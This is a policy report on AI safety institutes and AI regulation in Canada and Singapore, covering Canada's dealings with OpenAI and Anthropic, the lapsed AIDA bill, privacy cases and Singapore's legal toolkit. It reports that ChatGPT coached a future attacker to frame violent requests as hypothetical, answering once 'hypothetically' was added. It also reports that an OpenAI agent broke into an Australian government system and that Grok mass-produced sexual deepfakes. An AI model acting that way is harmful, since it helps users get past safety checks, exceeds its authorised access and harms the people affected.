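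The institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch. The post advises evaluators on what to disclose about their tests so that others can understand and trust the results. This is useful because two tests of the same model can produce different results only because one team tried harder. But the institute's web page lists no evaluation of its own that names a commercial model, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well it follows the advice.

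### How the institute gets access to models

At the launch, the government was still deciding whether the institute would try to test models before their release and which risks it would check for, a senior official told Hemmadi. The institute has since signed its memorandum with Cohere, the Canadian developer. Before the launch, Cohere's head of global government affairs, Melika Carroll, said that start-ups would be more likely to take part if tests covered problems their customers cared about, such as privacy and security. She also wanted governments to recognise each other's assessments and share information about threats with companies.

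Foreign developers, which make most of the leading models, are harder to bring in. When Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, no Canadian department was included, according to The Logic. Solomon met the company, and his office told Global News that discussions were "constructive". In June 2026 Anthropic extended access from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, including the Canadian government.

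That access runs through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The centre's main aim is to find and fix weaknesses in Canadian systems. Checking how the model itself might fail or help an attacker is closer to the institute's job, but Solomon did not mention the institute in his statement. The government might let the institute's testers work with the centre if Anthropic's terms allow it.

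The institute can also learn from allies. On 13 October 2026, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two countries will regularly exchange information on the abilities and risks of frontier models. They will send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, though neither country has promised to carry them out.

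This may be the most practical way for a small institute to learn about an unreleased model, since Britain already has the testers and many of the agreements. But Canada would depend on Britain's voluntary access, which broke down for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first Anthropic model that the British institute could not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so a Canadian team waiting for British results would have received none.

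### What the government asked of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including six at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. The company did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. It discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

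Solomon called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February and found its answers lacking, The Logic reported. The next day the minister offered the company a chance to set out "concrete" actions before the government turned to legislation, according to Boynton (2026), in *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?*. O’Leary's letter followed on 26 February, and Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video on 4 March. By the end of that call, OpenAI had agreed to:

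- work with Canadian officials and experts on its criteria for reporting users to the police;
- set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force;
- direct users in distress to local support services;
- improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts;
- review cases it had flagged in the past against its newer standards;
- provide a report on its new systems for identifying the most dangerous users.

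The first four were already in O'Leary's letter in some form. Solomon himself requested the review of past cases, as his statement in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* shows. This may be the most valuable item on the list, because it could uncover other people OpenAI had banned but never reported. However, it leaves OpenAI to check its own earlier decisions.

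According to Bélisle-Pipon (2026), the promises also included an offer to give Canadian experts access to the company's safety office. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, saw the promises as an attempt to avoid regulation. The timing supports this reading, since they came within days of a threat to legislate. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police months before the meeting, and that it would report the June 2025 account under the newer rules. If so, Canadian pressure does not explain the most important change.

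### The part the institute played

After the call with Altman, the minister announced that Canada's institute would examine OpenAI's model and give the minister's office technical advice, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter does not mention the institute.

On 10 April Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). The institute, a ministry office with no power to demand anything, had apparently obtained the company's internal material in about five weeks. The minister's attention is probably why it was so quick, and an institute further from government might have waited much longer.

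It is less clear what the institute received. "Protocols" suggests OpenAI's written rules for flagging, banning and reporting users. Reading those rules is different from testing the model, which Solomon had first described, or seeing how reviewers applied the rules to a real account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI had looked at the account and decided against calling the police, a decision that an ordinary model evaluation would not examine.

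The government does not appear to have published the institute's report by early December 2026, but *Mother Jones* described the contents of both accounts in September, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). ChatGPT had reportedly explained to the attacker why the first account's content was flagged, and advised presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical. In one exchange, it refused a request about an attack, then answered after the user added the word "hypothetically".

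The institute could test that weakness from an ordinary account by repeating refused requests with small changes. Only OpenAI can show whether its monitoring ever flagged the second account. Mark Follman, the magazine's reporter, asked the company about this, but it declined to answer. The institute may already know, but because it advises the minister's office, the minister would probably decide whether to tell the public.

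### If OpenAI had refused

Solomon only made requests, which are the weakest power a government has. If OpenAI had declined, the minister could have criticised it in public, stopped the government from buying its products or proposed a law. He relied mainly on the threat of a law, telling the company that it must protect children "or the hammer comes down". The threat had some force because few companies want a government to write rules in anger. But a bill takes months or years to pass, and the resulting law might not apply to documents about a decision from June 2025.

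Other Canadian authorities could have compelled OpenAI to cooperate on narrower matters. Police can get court orders for evidence of a crime, although they may need American help to obtain records held in the United States. A parliamentary committee can summon a witness who is in Canada, while a minister can only invite one. Families who sue the company can ask a court to order it to disclose relevant records, and the Privacy Commissioner can investigate its use of personal data. None of these powers would have given the institute a model to test or let Solomon order OpenAI to report more users to the police.

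The same limits apply to the promises OpenAI did make to a minister. The ministry could not fine the company if it let its police contact lapse or never finished reviewing old cases.

### The institute in the 2026 AI strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the government promises C$50 million to expand the institute's ability to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. If all of this is new money, it doubles the original budget. The strategy sets no period for the spending, so the size of the yearly increase is unknown.

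Transparent evaluations would be a real change if the institute published its results and named the models, because publicity is one of the few ways it can apply pressure without a statute. As in Korea and Japan, a poor result for a domestic developer would be awkward, because the strategy also commits the government to help Canadian AI "champions" grow and to become an important customer of theirs.

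The strategy's chapter on protecting Canadians promises new laws on privacy and online safety, but its plans for the institute include neither a statute nor a right of access to models. It proposes that the government "proactively work with" frontier developers to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. This continues the approach the government took with Anthropic and OpenAI.

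The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification, a label for trustworthy AI products, could give companies that want it a commercial reason to open their products to testers, especially if public bodies preferred certified products. The strategy does not assign the testing to the institute. Even if the institute took it on, certification would have the most influence on companies that needed to win Canadian customers' trust, and a developer whose chatbot millions of Canadians already used could do without the label.

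## The Canadian bill that would have let a minister audit and stop AI systems

Between 2022 and 2025, Canada's Parliament had before it a bill that would have given a minister most of the powers Evan Solomon lacked when dealing with OpenAI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other two parts dealt mainly with privacy. The bill was still in committee when prorogation ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, so it lapsed. The government has not reintroduced the AI part.

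### What companies would have had to do

The bill would have applied to private companies that traded across provincial or national borders, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a guide to the original text. It would not have applied to federal government institutions, or to products under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the intelligence agencies.

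Most of the duties concerned "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later by regulation. The bill would have required a company responsible for such a system to identify and reduce its risks, check that the safeguards worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to tell the minister as soon as feasible.

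Under the bill, a system caused harm if it hurt someone physically or psychologically, damaged their property or cost them money. A system that spread false news during an election might therefore do serious damage without meeting this definition.

### The minister's powers

The original bill let the minister give a company several kinds of order:

- Sections 13 and 14 covered records. The minister could demand a company's general records at any time, but needed reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output before demanding the fuller records on it.
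- Section 15 covered audits. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken its duties, it had to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, as the minister chose. The company paid in either case.
- Section 16 let the minister order the company to deal with anything in the audit report.
- Section 17 let the minister order a high-impact system out of use if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm.
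- Section 18 let the minister make a company publish information about its compliance, but not its confidential business information.

The stop order was the strongest of these powers because it did not require a breach. The minister could have made a company switch off its system even if the company had kept every record and passed every audit. Korea's science ministry, by contrast, must identify a breach of duty before it can order anything.

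The minister could file any of these orders in the Federal Court, which would make it enforceable as an order of that court. A company that ignored it would then risk punishment for contempt.

The original bill gave officials no power to enter premises or test a system themselves. They would have had to rely on the auditor's report and the company's records. Those records needed only to describe the company's safety measures in general terms, so a minister might not have learned how often the measures failed.

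### The maximum penalties

Criminal courts, not the minister, would have imposed the fines. The maximum fine would have depended on the offence and on whether prosecutors proceeded by summary conviction or by indictment, the procedure for more serious cases.

| Offence | Company, on indictment | Company, on summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties on AI systems, obstructing officials or auditors, or misleading them | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue | C$5 million or 2% of global revenue | A fine, limited to C$50,000 on summary conviction |
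| Using personal data known to come from a crime, recklessly or knowingly releasing a system that then causes serious harm, or using one to defraud the public | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | C$20 million or 4% of global revenue | A fine, up to five years less a day in prison, or both |

For companies, the higher of the two figures would have applied. C$25 million is about US$18 million. A company could have avoided conviction for breaking its duties by proving it had taken due care. The bill would also have let the government create administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, and set the amounts in later regulations.

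Under the Canadian bill, the imaginary company with revenue of 1 trillion won could have faced a fine of 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum, for failing to manage a high-impact system's risks.

### The commissioner inside the industry ministry

The minister could designate a senior official as the AI and Data Commissioner and delegate any of these powers to that person, except the power to make regulations. The original bill did not require the minister to fill the post. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* described the commissioner's job as supporting the minister, for example by monitoring companies and ordering audits.

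Critics objected that the bill would have given the minister too many powers and a conflict of interest. The industry ministry promotes the growth of Canadian AI companies, and its minister would have had to decide whether to stop one of their products. An official who served under that minister could hardly have overruled the decision.

In November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent a Commons committee a letter with the full text of proposed amendments (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). The amendments gave investigative power directly to the AI commissioner. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one, and explain why in writing. The commissioner also had to publish an annual report on enforcement.

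This answered about half of the objection. The commissioner would now judge whether there were grounds for an audit, so a minister could no longer prevent one by not ordering it. But the commissioner would still work in the ministry, and only the minister could order a company to fix or withdraw a system, so a minister who wanted to protect a company could ignore a damning audit. If the commissioner's post were vacant, its powers would pass to the minister, so the government could have undone the reform by not appointing anyone.

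After the amendments, critics pointed out that the commissioner would still not be independent. The digital rights group OpenMedia asked the government to consult the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, on concerns that included this one.

### Other changes in the amendments

The bill had left "high-impact" to be defined later. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. The government could change the list by regulation.

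They also extended the bill to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Before releasing one for the first time, a company would have had to assess the system's risks, test its safeguards and have a qualified third party check that the company had met its duties. This would have been a real check, although the company would have arranged it.

The biggest change for investigators would have let the AI commissioner enter a company's premises, copy data and test its AI systems. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's merged version of the old and new text, includes an express power to "conduct or cause to be conducted any testing" of a system or model. Neither Korea's law nor Japan's gives officials such a clear right to run their own tests.

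The commissioner could have used this right only with reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken its duties or was likely to. Companies would not have had to show compliance during research and development, so the commissioner probably could not have demanded an unreleased model.

Besides acting on imminent danger, the minister would have gained the power to order an audited company to take a system off the market if the system could not be made to comply with the law.

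### From a demand for records to a stop order

Suppose a Toronto company with annual revenue of C$1 billion sells an app that tells people across Canada whether their symptoms need urgent care. Champagne's letter gives health advice over the internet as an example of a high-impact use, provided that the product is not a medical device, which Health Canada already regulates. The app tells three people with chest pain to rest at home, and they die. Under the amended bill, the case might have gone like this:

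1. The company has reason to suspect its app, so it must assess whether the app caused serious harm. If it concludes that the app did, it must take the app offline until it has better safeguards and send the commissioner a report. The company blames the users for describing their symptoms badly, and keeps the app running.
2. A newspaper reports the deaths. The commissioner orders the company to hand over its accountability framework, the written policies it must keep on managing the app's risks. The policies do not mention testing the app's advice on heart attacks.
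3. The commissioner now has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and opens an audit. Inspectors enter the company's office, copy its test results and give the app 500 descriptions of heart attacks. It fails to recommend urgent care in 100 of them.
4. The minister could order the company to send every user who reports chest pain to the emergency services. But the app is still giving dangerous advice, so the minister orders it out of use immediately.
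5. The company refuses. The minister files the order in the Federal Court, and the company's managers must now defy a court to keep the app running.

Prosecutors could also have charged the company with failing to manage the app's risks. At the original bill's maximum of 3% of revenue, the fine could have reached C$30 million.

The weak point is the first step, the company's report. The original bill required a company to notify the minister when harm was likely. The amendments would instead have required a report only if the company's own assessment confirmed the danger. A company that wrongly judged its product safe would have reported nothing, and the commissioner would have had to learn of any deaths from someone else.

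The same duty covered serious harm that resulted "directly or indirectly" from the use of a general-purpose system. If OpenAI had concluded after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, the bill would have required the company to take the chatbot offline until it had better safeguards, even though several million Canadians used it. A government might have hesitated to enforce that, but it could at least have demanded OpenAI's assessment instead of waiting to see what the company chose to share.

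### What the Privacy Commissioner can compel now

Canada still has no general AI law, so officials can compel a developer only under laws written for other purposes. Health Canada can keep an unsafe diagnostic program off the market if it is a medical device. The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, who is independent of the government, has investigated AI developers more closely than any other federal official.

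The Privacy Commissioner enforces the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). In an investigation, the office can summon witnesses and enter a company's premises. A court can fine a company up to C$100,000 for obstructing the investigation. But after the investigation, the commissioner can only recommend changes. A binding order requires a separate case in the Federal Court.

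The investigation of OpenAI shows that a privacy regulator can learn a lot about an AI company. Dufresne's office opened it in May 2023 with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the investigators obtained detailed written answers and the results of OpenAI's own evaluations of its privacy measures. They also interviewed employees by video, in Canada and at the company's headquarters in San Francisco.

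OpenAI challenged the regulators' jurisdiction, partly because it had no staff or office in Canada before it launched ChatGPT there. The regulators replied that OpenAI had trained its models on Canadians' personal data and sold its service in Canada. Their reasoning is a useful precedent for regulators dealing with foreign developers.

The investigators also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, but only as ordinary users could. OpenAI had found that between 20% and 50% of certain kinds of answers were inaccurate, and it could not show that answers containing personal information were more accurate. Outside testing could have exposed mistakes about people, but only OpenAI could tell the investigators that it lacked this evidence.

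The findings came out on 6 May 2026, almost three years after the investigation began. OpenAI had retired both models by then. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information and had not obtained valid consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI had already begun filtering personal details out of its training data. It promised further changes within three or six months, with quarterly reports until it had made them all.

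Dufresne's office therefore considered the complaint "conditionally resolved". The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta called it unresolved because their laws have different rules on consent, and OpenAI had trained its models on data collected from the web. Provincial regulators can issue binding orders, but the summary of the case mentions none against OpenAI.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway, because it had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT more accurate and other countries' regulators were also investigating it. The statutory powers made more difference to how much evidence became public. The privacy investigation was very slow but produced a long public account of what OpenAI had done. Canada's institute got OpenAI's protocols much faster, but the public has not seen its report.

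### When a company refuses

OpenAI accepted enough of the recommendations to satisfy the federal office, but the owners of Grok did not. Privacy Commissioner Dufresne was already investigating X's use of personal data to train AI, and in January 2026 he expanded the inquiry to cover sexualised images of real people, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) names both X and xAI, the developer of Grok. Dufresne cited researchers who found that Grok was at one point making well over 6,000 such images an hour, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

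This investigation took only five months. On 11 June 2026 the commissioner found that both companies had broken the law, and recommended that they suspend the image tool until it had proper privacy safeguards. The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and restricted the tool, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that xAI accepted some of the recommendations, but that the commissioner found X was still breaking the law.

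Reuters' *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes* (2026) reported that the commissioner had no authority to order changes or fine the company. The privacy part of the lapsed bill would have let him issue binding orders and recommend penalties to a new tribunal. The AI part, as amended, would have let the minister order Grok's image tool taken out of use if it created a risk of imminent and serious harm, including psychological harm.

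### The 2026 privacy bill

Four days after the Grok findings, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA. The bill would transfer the Privacy Commissioner's work on private companies to a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the commission as independent, with five full-time members, one of whom would lead privacy investigations.

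| Power | Privacy Commissioner now | New commission under Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Summon witnesses and enter premises | Yes | Yes |
| Issue a temporary order in an emergency | No | Yes |
| Order a company to comply | No | Yes |
| Impose a penalty directly | No | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine from a court | C$100,000 | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is higher |

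With these powers, a regulator could have ordered X to suspend Grok's image tool and penalised it for refusing. The commission would also be outside the industry ministry, and this addresses the main objection to the AI commissioner. But it would have to consider economic growth, competition and innovation in its decisions, so some tension between promoting and policing the industry would remain.

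But Bill C-36 is a privacy law. It would give people the right to an explanation when an automated system makes an important decision about them, and the right to put their case to an employee who can review it. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that the bill contains nothing like the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The risk that a model might help someone attack a power grid would not entitle the commission to audit it. Nor could the commission order the Toronto company's app offline for giving wrong medical advice, unless the company had also misused personal data.

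A separate bill, C-34, would create the commission. It appears to be the bill the government announced on 10 June to make social media and AI chatbots safer for children. Parliament would need to pass both bills for the new privacy powers to work as planned. As of late August 2026, C-36 had completed only its first reading, and members had not yet debated it (Parliament of Canada, 2026).

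## Singapore's university institute and the regulator beside it

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The centre does the research, and a regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), handles policy. IMDA also licenses telephone companies and broadcasters, enforces the data-protection law and promotes the technology industry. It can search and fine a company that misuses personal data, but neither IMDA nor the centre can demand a model just to find out whether the model is dangerous.

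### What the designation did

The Digital Trust Centre is older than the institute. On 1 June 2022 Josephine Teo, then the minister for communications and information, announced that IMDA had appointed NTU to set up the centre, according to EDB, the government's investment promotion agency. The centre's subject was "trust technologies", such as methods that let two companies analyse their combined data without showing it to each other. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funder, gave it S$50 million (about US$39 million) over five years from 1 October 2022. The centre says it launched in November 2022.

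IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit. Neither IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* nor NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) mentions an act or a formal order, so the designation seems to have been an administrative decision that gave an existing centre a title and a new field of research. IMDA could presumably move the title to another centre by making another announcement.

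A designation by act of parliament can carry much greater powers. Section 5 of the Personal Data Protection Act designates IMDA as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission, and other sections let the commission investigate and punish companies. No act gives Singapore's institute comparable powers.

The centre has no legal personality of its own, so a developer whose secrets leaked from it would probably have to sue NTU, which is a non-profit company. The centre's executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, is an NTU professor. Its researchers are probably NTU employees too, because the centre cannot sign employment contracts. IMDA employs the officials on its side of the institute.

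The grant is S$10 million a year, and the government announced it before ChatGPT existed. It has to pay for AI safety as well as privacy technology, research grants, a test environment for businesses and the training of 100 specialists. The five-year grant ends in September 2027, so the centre will soon need a new one unless the government has already arranged it. IMDA will strongly influence that decision because it gave the centre its title and part of its money. A university post may protect researchers from day-to-day political pressure, but the centre still depends on government funding.

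### How the centre and IMDA divide the work

The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes IMDA as its overall government agency. IMDA develops basic policy and deals with foreign governments and their institutes, while the centre does the technical work in partnership with IMDA. If the centre's researchers found a serious fault in a model, IMDA would have to decide whether to respond with new guidance or a complaint to the developer.

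Much of the testing concerns language. As in Korea, results in English may not hold for local languages, and a test written in one country may miss insults that people in another would recognise. Singapore's institute worked with Japan's on translating local safety tests into several languages. It also worked with Canada's institute to study whether language models that mark other models' answers are equally strict in every language. If they are not, a model can look safer in one language only because its answers were marked more leniently.

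The institute also took part in the international network's tests of AI agents in several languages, using Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing tool. It worked with Korea's institute on agents that leak data. It studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting AI think for them, and has run workshops and red-teaming contests for researchers elsewhere in Asia.

The Digital Trust Centre lists six funded research projects, three at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. Their subjects include unfair treatment by AI systems, false answers and harmful images. The centre's wider research topics include watermarks and the use of one language model to attack another. Another of these topics, teaching language models specialist knowledge, looks more like product development than safety research.

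This work is useful, particularly in a country with four official languages. But the institute's two main testing areas are languages and agents, and it does not list tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In September 2026 Teo, by then the minister for digital development and information, said that Singapore had to strengthen its ability to evaluate advanced models (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

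### A promoter with a regulator's powers

IMDA is a statutory board, a public body set up by an act of Parliament, with its own legal personality and outside the ministries. The government formed it in 2016 by merging the bodies in charge of telecoms and media. It is responsible for both developing the digital economy and regulating parts of it. Critics of Canada's lapsed AI bill objected to the industry ministry having the same two roles.

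This combination lets IMDA's policy staff ask colleagues who conduct investigations what a company is likely to hide, and lets the institute's researchers explain technical evidence to the agency's staff. But IMDA may not use a privacy investigation as an excuse to get a model for the institute to test, because each of its powers is limited to a particular purpose.

Four laws could matter most to an AI developer. IMDA enforces the first two. The government planned the Online Safety Commission as a body under IMDA, according to Mothership's *S'pore plans new Online Safety Commission* (2025). The Cyber Security Agency is a separate government body.

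| Law | Who acts | What triggers it | Strongest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | IMDA, as the Personal Data Protection Commission | Suspected misuse or poor protection of personal data | Demands for documents, entry, orders and financial penalties |
| Broadcasting Act | IMDA | Harmful content on social media, or breach of a code by a large platform | Blocking orders and financial penalties |
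| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Commissioner of Online Safety | A report of a listed online harm | Removal orders, blocking and prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Act | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | A cyber threat or incident, or control of critical infrastructure | Demands for records, entry in serious cases, orders and prosecution |

### Data protection

The data-protection law gives officials in Singapore their clearest way to get access to a developer's files. It applies to organisations that collect, use or disclose personal data in Singapore, even if they have no office there, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Singapore*.

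In an investigation, the commission can order a company to produce documents and information, and its inspectors can enter premises without a warrant. The inspectors must normally give at least two working days' written notice and explain the subject of the investigation, under the provision in Proteus Cyber's *Power to enter premises without warrant*. The Act relaxes the notice rule in some cases where the suspected organisation occupies the premises.

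With a warrant, inspectors can use reasonable force to enter. According to Proteus Cyber's *Power to enter premises under warrant*, they can then search the premises, copy documents, and search people whom they reasonably believe to be carrying relevant material. A company could not simply keep them out, whereas it perhaps could under Korea's AI law.

If the commission finds a breach, it can order the company to stop using the data or to destroy it. Since October 2022 the maximum financial penalty has been S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. That could hurt a company with a large business in Singapore, but would barely affect a developer that earns billions elsewhere and little there.

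Like its counterparts in the other three countries, the commission can act only on matters that involve personal data, so it could not investigate a model for explaining how to disable a water plant. The Act also has gaps in its privacy protection. It generally lets organisations collect publicly available personal data without consent, so a developer that trained a model on public web pages might succeed in Singapore with a defence that failed for OpenAI in Canada. It also exempts public agencies, which follow separate government rules.

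The company responsible for a data leak may not be the one that built the AI tool involved. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament in October 2026 about an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a food company, who exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses by sending emails with an AI-generated script. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that Tan concluded employers need to know which AI tools their staff use. The food company was responsible for its customers' data, and the developer of the AI tool had probably broken no data-protection rule.

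### Online-safety orders

Under the Broadcasting Act, IMDA can order a social media service to stop users in Singapore from seeing especially harmful content, such as child sexual abuse or encouragement of terrorism. If the service refuses, IMDA can have internet providers block it. The largest platforms must also follow a code of practice. *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* (Koh, 2026) says that platforms such as Facebook and TikTok have to moderate content, give users a way to report it and protect children from harmful advertisements. IMDA can impose a penalty of up to S$1 million on a platform that breaks the code.

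These rules suit a social network better than a chatbot. Many people can see a harmful post, and IMDA can identify it. A chatbot writes a new answer for one user in private, so there may be nothing for anyone else to report or take down.

Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025 to give victims a faster remedy, according to MinLaw's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*. Mothership (2026) reported that the Act covers 13 categories of harm and that the government started with five: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), the abuse of intimate images and image-based child abuse.

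The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. It can order the person who posted harmful material, the administrator of an online group or the platform to act, and disobeying an order is a crime. If a platform or administrator still refuses, the commission can tell internet providers to block the page and app stores to stop distributing the platform's app, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026). A foreign company with no staff in Singapore might ignore a fine, but Apple and Google would probably obey an order about their own stores.

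The commission handled more than 500 reports in its first two months (Zachariah, 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months*).

The commission is less independent than its name suggests. According to the copy of section 5 published by LawPlayer (2025), the minister may give the commissioner general or specific directions, consistent with the Act, on how to use these powers, and the commissioner must follow them. This makes it easier for the government to insist on action in an urgent case and to shield a company it wants to keep in the country.

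If a user in Singapore posted a sexual image that Grok had made of a real person, the commission could order X to remove it and restrict the user's account. It probably could not order xAI to change Grok so that it refused to make such images, because the commission's orders deal with particular material and the people or services that spread it. Victims would have to report each new image. A model that gave instructions for making a poison would be even further outside the commission's work, because the Act is about abuse that people suffer online.

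### Cybersecurity law

Of the four laws, the Cybersecurity Act is the most relevant to the dangers that governments fear from frontier models. It applies to the owners of critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity, water and banking. These owners must report serious incidents and have their systems audited, and the Act allows outside auditors.

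The commissioner can also investigate a cyber threat or incident that involves other people. Investigators can question witnesses and demand records. In a serious case, they can enter premises, inspect an affected computer and order measures to contain the threat. If criminals used a developer's model to attack a Singapore bank, those powers could extend to the developer's records as well as the bank's.

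But the Act defines a cyber threat as an act or activity that endangers a computer without lawful authority, and a model's ability to break into computers is not in itself an act. A developer could build an extremely capable hacking tool and keep it in a laboratory, or sell it to careful customers, without causing an incident that the commissioner could investigate.

The gap became a political issue after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne. Alex Yam, a Singaporean MP, asked whether developers had to notify the local authorities promptly. In AsiaOne's account, Tan answered that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility, but mentioned no such duty. He said that organisations in Singapore had to protect themselves and could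 not wait for others to tell them about an attack, and that the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules.

Tan's advice is sensible, because criminals do not report their attacks. But a developer that discovers its own agent has broken into a hospital has the logs, knows which weakness the agent used, and could warn other hospitals within hours. Hospitals need that warning even if their defences are good.

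### Why Singapore has no general AI law

The government argues that existing laws already cover many of the ways AI can hurt people. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) listed the data-protection, broadcasting and workplace-fairness laws, along with guidelines for finance, health care and legal services. In July 2026 it gave the example of an employer that uses AI to choose staff (MDDI, 2026). Once the Workplace Fairness Act is in force, that employer must follow the same fair-hiring rules as one that reads every application by hand.

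If those laws prove inadequate, the government is willing to add narrow ones. It has already banned some uses of manipulated content about election candidates. The updated National AI Strategy promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Alex Yeo, another member of Parliament, quoted that phrase and asked what would make a use of AI risky enough to regulate. The ministry gave no threshold, replying that it depended on how people used the technology, what harm it might cause and whether existing measures worked.

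This approach avoids some of Korea's problems. Singapore does not need to define "high-impact AI" before it can protect a job applicant, and companies do not have to ask two regulators about one hiring system. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model before release, when nobody has yet used it for hiring or fraud. Japan's working group found the same gap in Japan's industry laws.

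Another reason is that the technology and the tests are immature. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked whether Singapore would require content filters and watermarks, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with its guidelines. The ministry replied in February that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it would update its policies as they matured (MDDI, 2026).

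That is a fair objection to making every developer pass a fixed safety test, since a bad test could favour models that had only learned to pass it. But it is a weak objection to compulsory incident reports, because a developer does not need an agreed benchmark to report that its agent has entered someone else's computer.

Singapore is a small market, so its ministers may also share the British business secretary's fear of losing access to foreign models, although the ministry did not give this reason in those replies. Singapore's businesses and government depend heavily on those models. According to Anthropic, people in Singapore use its Claude models nearly six times as much as would be expected from the country's population alone.

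### What the voluntary frameworks contain

IMDA has published guidance on AI since 2019. The newest main document is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Teo launched at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) summarises its four steps:

1. Assess the risks and limit what the agent can do.
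2. Make people accountable at the points that matter most.
3. Apply technical controls from development to daily use.
4. Give users the information and training they need to act responsibly.

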